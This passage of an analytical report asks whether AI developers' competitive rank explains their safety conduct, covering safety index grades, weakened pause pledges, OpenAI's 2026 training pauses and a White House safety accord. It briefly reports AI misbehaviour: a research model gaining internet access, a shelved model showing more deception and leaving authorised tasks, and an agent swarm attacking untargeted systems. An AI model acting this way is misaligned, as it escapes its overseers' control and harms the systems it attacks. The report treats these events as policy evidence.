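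The agencies advised American companies to detect suspicious accounts, share intelligence and "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers. Altering answers goes beyond denying a rival an input and comes close to sabotage, since the rival would train on deliberately spoiled data. Customers wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers without knowing it.

### Safety ratings by rank

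The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is the newest broad comparison of safety conduct. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. The table shows the overall scores, which run from 0 to 4.3, and results for two of the six areas. "Safety frameworks" covers a company's written plans for managing severe risks, and "current harms" relies heavily on tests of the models.

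| Developer | Country | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | C− | D− |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D− | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D− | C− |
| SpaceXAI (rated as xAI) | US | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D− |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F |

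The three companies with the best scores are also the three that usually lead in capability. They average 2.32, compared with 0.75 for the other six. On its face, this is good evidence that challengers take more risk.

Much of the difference, however, comes from what companies publish. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral are the four companies without a published safety framework. The index depends mainly on public information, and the Future of Life Institute admits that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. In the area that relies most on testing, Z.ai and Alibaba get a C−, just below the C of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral told AFP the index did not suit its way of developing models. Mistral had also not answered the institute's survey.

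Meta and SpaceXAI were both rich American companies trying to catch up, but being behind did not affect them in the same way. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while SpaceXAI fell from fourth to seventh. The reviewers found no sign of a meaningful safety team at SpaceXAI, whereas Meta had published a fuller framework.

The ratings measure how careful a company is, so a highly rated company with a very capable model may still create more danger than a careless one with a weak model. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that it had used a model widely inside the company for some time before outside testers finished their work. If a new model is dangerous enough to do harm during internal use, the developer with the most capable models will run into the problem first.

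### Safeguards that depend on rivals

The reviewers also found that four leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. The reviewers could see this because each company had published a safety framework and then revised it. DeepSeek and Mistral had published no framework, so a count of weakened frameworks will make the leaders look worse than they are.

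Anthropic's case is the best documented. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Yet Anthropic was not trailing, as its Claude Opus 4.6 was the best American model on Arena in March.

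The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, explains the change as a collective action problem. If one company paused while careless ones went ahead, those companies would set the pace. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before keeping it had required any sacrifice. An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do depending on its rivals. The appendix's two promises to delay apply to models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress. The last row of the table follows from what the appendix leaves out.

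| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | Delay as needed to make a strong case for safety, but only while it has a significant lead |
| All rivals with such models have strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
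| The race is close and some rival is careless | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

This is close to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. The commitment is strongest when Anthropic is far ahead and disappears when a careless rival is close, which is the most dangerous situation in the model. The commitment in the second row works better. It resembles the strategy that did well in Fernández Domingos and Han's model, where a player starts by acting safely and then copies the other player. But Anthropic must first have strong evidence that every relevant rival is safe, and one secretive company could prevent that.

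In April 2025, OpenAI added a different clause to its Preparedness Framework, allowing it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. One of the index's reviewers still counted the clause as a retreat in 2026. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so the clause may be changed or removed.

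The conditions make the clause less permissive than it sounds, but "more protective than the rival's" is an easy standard when the rival has almost no protections. If every leader had such a clause, one careless release would give all of them an excuse to relax their protections. A challenger could then affect safety far more than its market share suggests, even without overtaking anyone, if it were capable enough to trigger the clause.

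### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI twice paused training in the late summer of 2026 while its rivals were close, which is hard to reconcile with the leader hypothesis that a company afraid of losing its place will press on. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that frontier training now has no live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds.

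OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported on 28 September. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. The decision visibly set OpenAI back against its competitors, as Google took first place on the Artificial Analysis index in October.

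The two pauses did little to reduce OpenAI's lead over Chinese competitors. Even if both had stopped all progress, they would have taken about 25 days, or 14 percent, off a six-month lead. But Google's and Anthropic's models were weeks away from OpenAI's or already ahead, so 25 days could decide who was first.

This is restraint, but the second pause was a reaction to an accident. A company whose models escape their limits also has to consider customers, lawsuits and regulators, so it may pause out of self-interest whatever its rank among developers. The record of pauses may also be incomplete, because OpenAI announced its own but outsiders would probably never hear of an unannounced pause by a more secretive challenger.

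### Calls to slow down and the White House accord

By the summer, several leaders were saying that the whole industry might need to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support one, but none of them offered to go first. The Future of Life Institute points out that these offers apply only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify.

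In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He was worried about AI that speeds up AI research, and about an incident in which a swarm of agents in a project between OpenAI and Hugging Face attacked systems that nobody had told it to target. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, and Musk wrote "Dario is right".

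A sceptic would say that a leader always likes a slower race because it preserves the lead. Musk's support weakens this reading a little, since his company was behind, but his three words committed him to nothing. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) offers the sceptic more support. He proposes legal speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without people, but also wants the United States to maintain its restrictions on chip exports to China. His plan would restrain close rivals by agreement while denying chips to more distant ones.

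Amodei admits that Anthropic's success is part of the problem. He thinks that a leading company can pull others toward better safety practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company can also set an example from second place. Amodei concedes this in a footnote, though he thinks a second-place company's example has less force. If the difference is small, the safety argument for being first mostly disappears, leaving the commercial one.

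President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, during OpenAI's second pause. The executives were Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times.

The accord asks each company to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee the whole process (Yeni Şafak, *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

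None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, which is why the accord changes so little in Gan's model. Meeting the accord's terms would also take much more change at some signatories than at others. Anthropic already had outside reviewers and a procedure for briefing its trustees, while SpaceXAI had a failing grade for governance. Leaders and challengers both signed, so signing is weak evidence of who is more willing to hold back. Better evidence would be whether SpaceXAI appoints an auditor and a board committee, and whether it ever delays a model because of what they find.

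### Explanations other than rank

Governments watch the leading developers more closely, and some of those developers' caution was not voluntary. In June 2026 the US government suspended Claude Fable 5 for more than two weeks because of what such models could do in cyberattacks. At the government's request, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners before releasing it to the public on 9 July. Chinese developers answer to different rules, and the index's reviewers thought that the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own initiative.

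Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had filed confidential draft papers for a stock market listing and xAI had raised $20 billion while the heads of both companies were endorsing a slower pace. Investors want growth but also dislike disasters, which gives companies financial reasons both to release products quickly and to make cautious statements. Neither clearly shows what a company believes about the race.

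Timing is a further difficulty. A large model takes months to plan and train, so a company's rank on release day may differ from its rank when it decided to build the model. Google probably committed to its autumn models while it was behind. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge the same day the US defence secretary gave the company until the end of the week to loosen its limits on military use, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. The pledge and the military limits were separate policies, but the timing makes it harder to treat Anthropic's February 2026 decision as simply a response to competitors.

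Comparing a company with itself over time avoids some of these problems, because its culture and home country stay much the same. OpenAI was among the leaders both when it wrote its rival-dependent clause in April 2025 and when it stopped its most important training runs in September 2026. Anthropic was near the top both when it abandoned its pause pledge and when Amodei asked the industry to slow down seven months later. Neither company's rank had changed enough to explain its reversal. Between each company's two decisions, its models had become much more capable, and agents had begun to attack systems that nobody had told them to touch.
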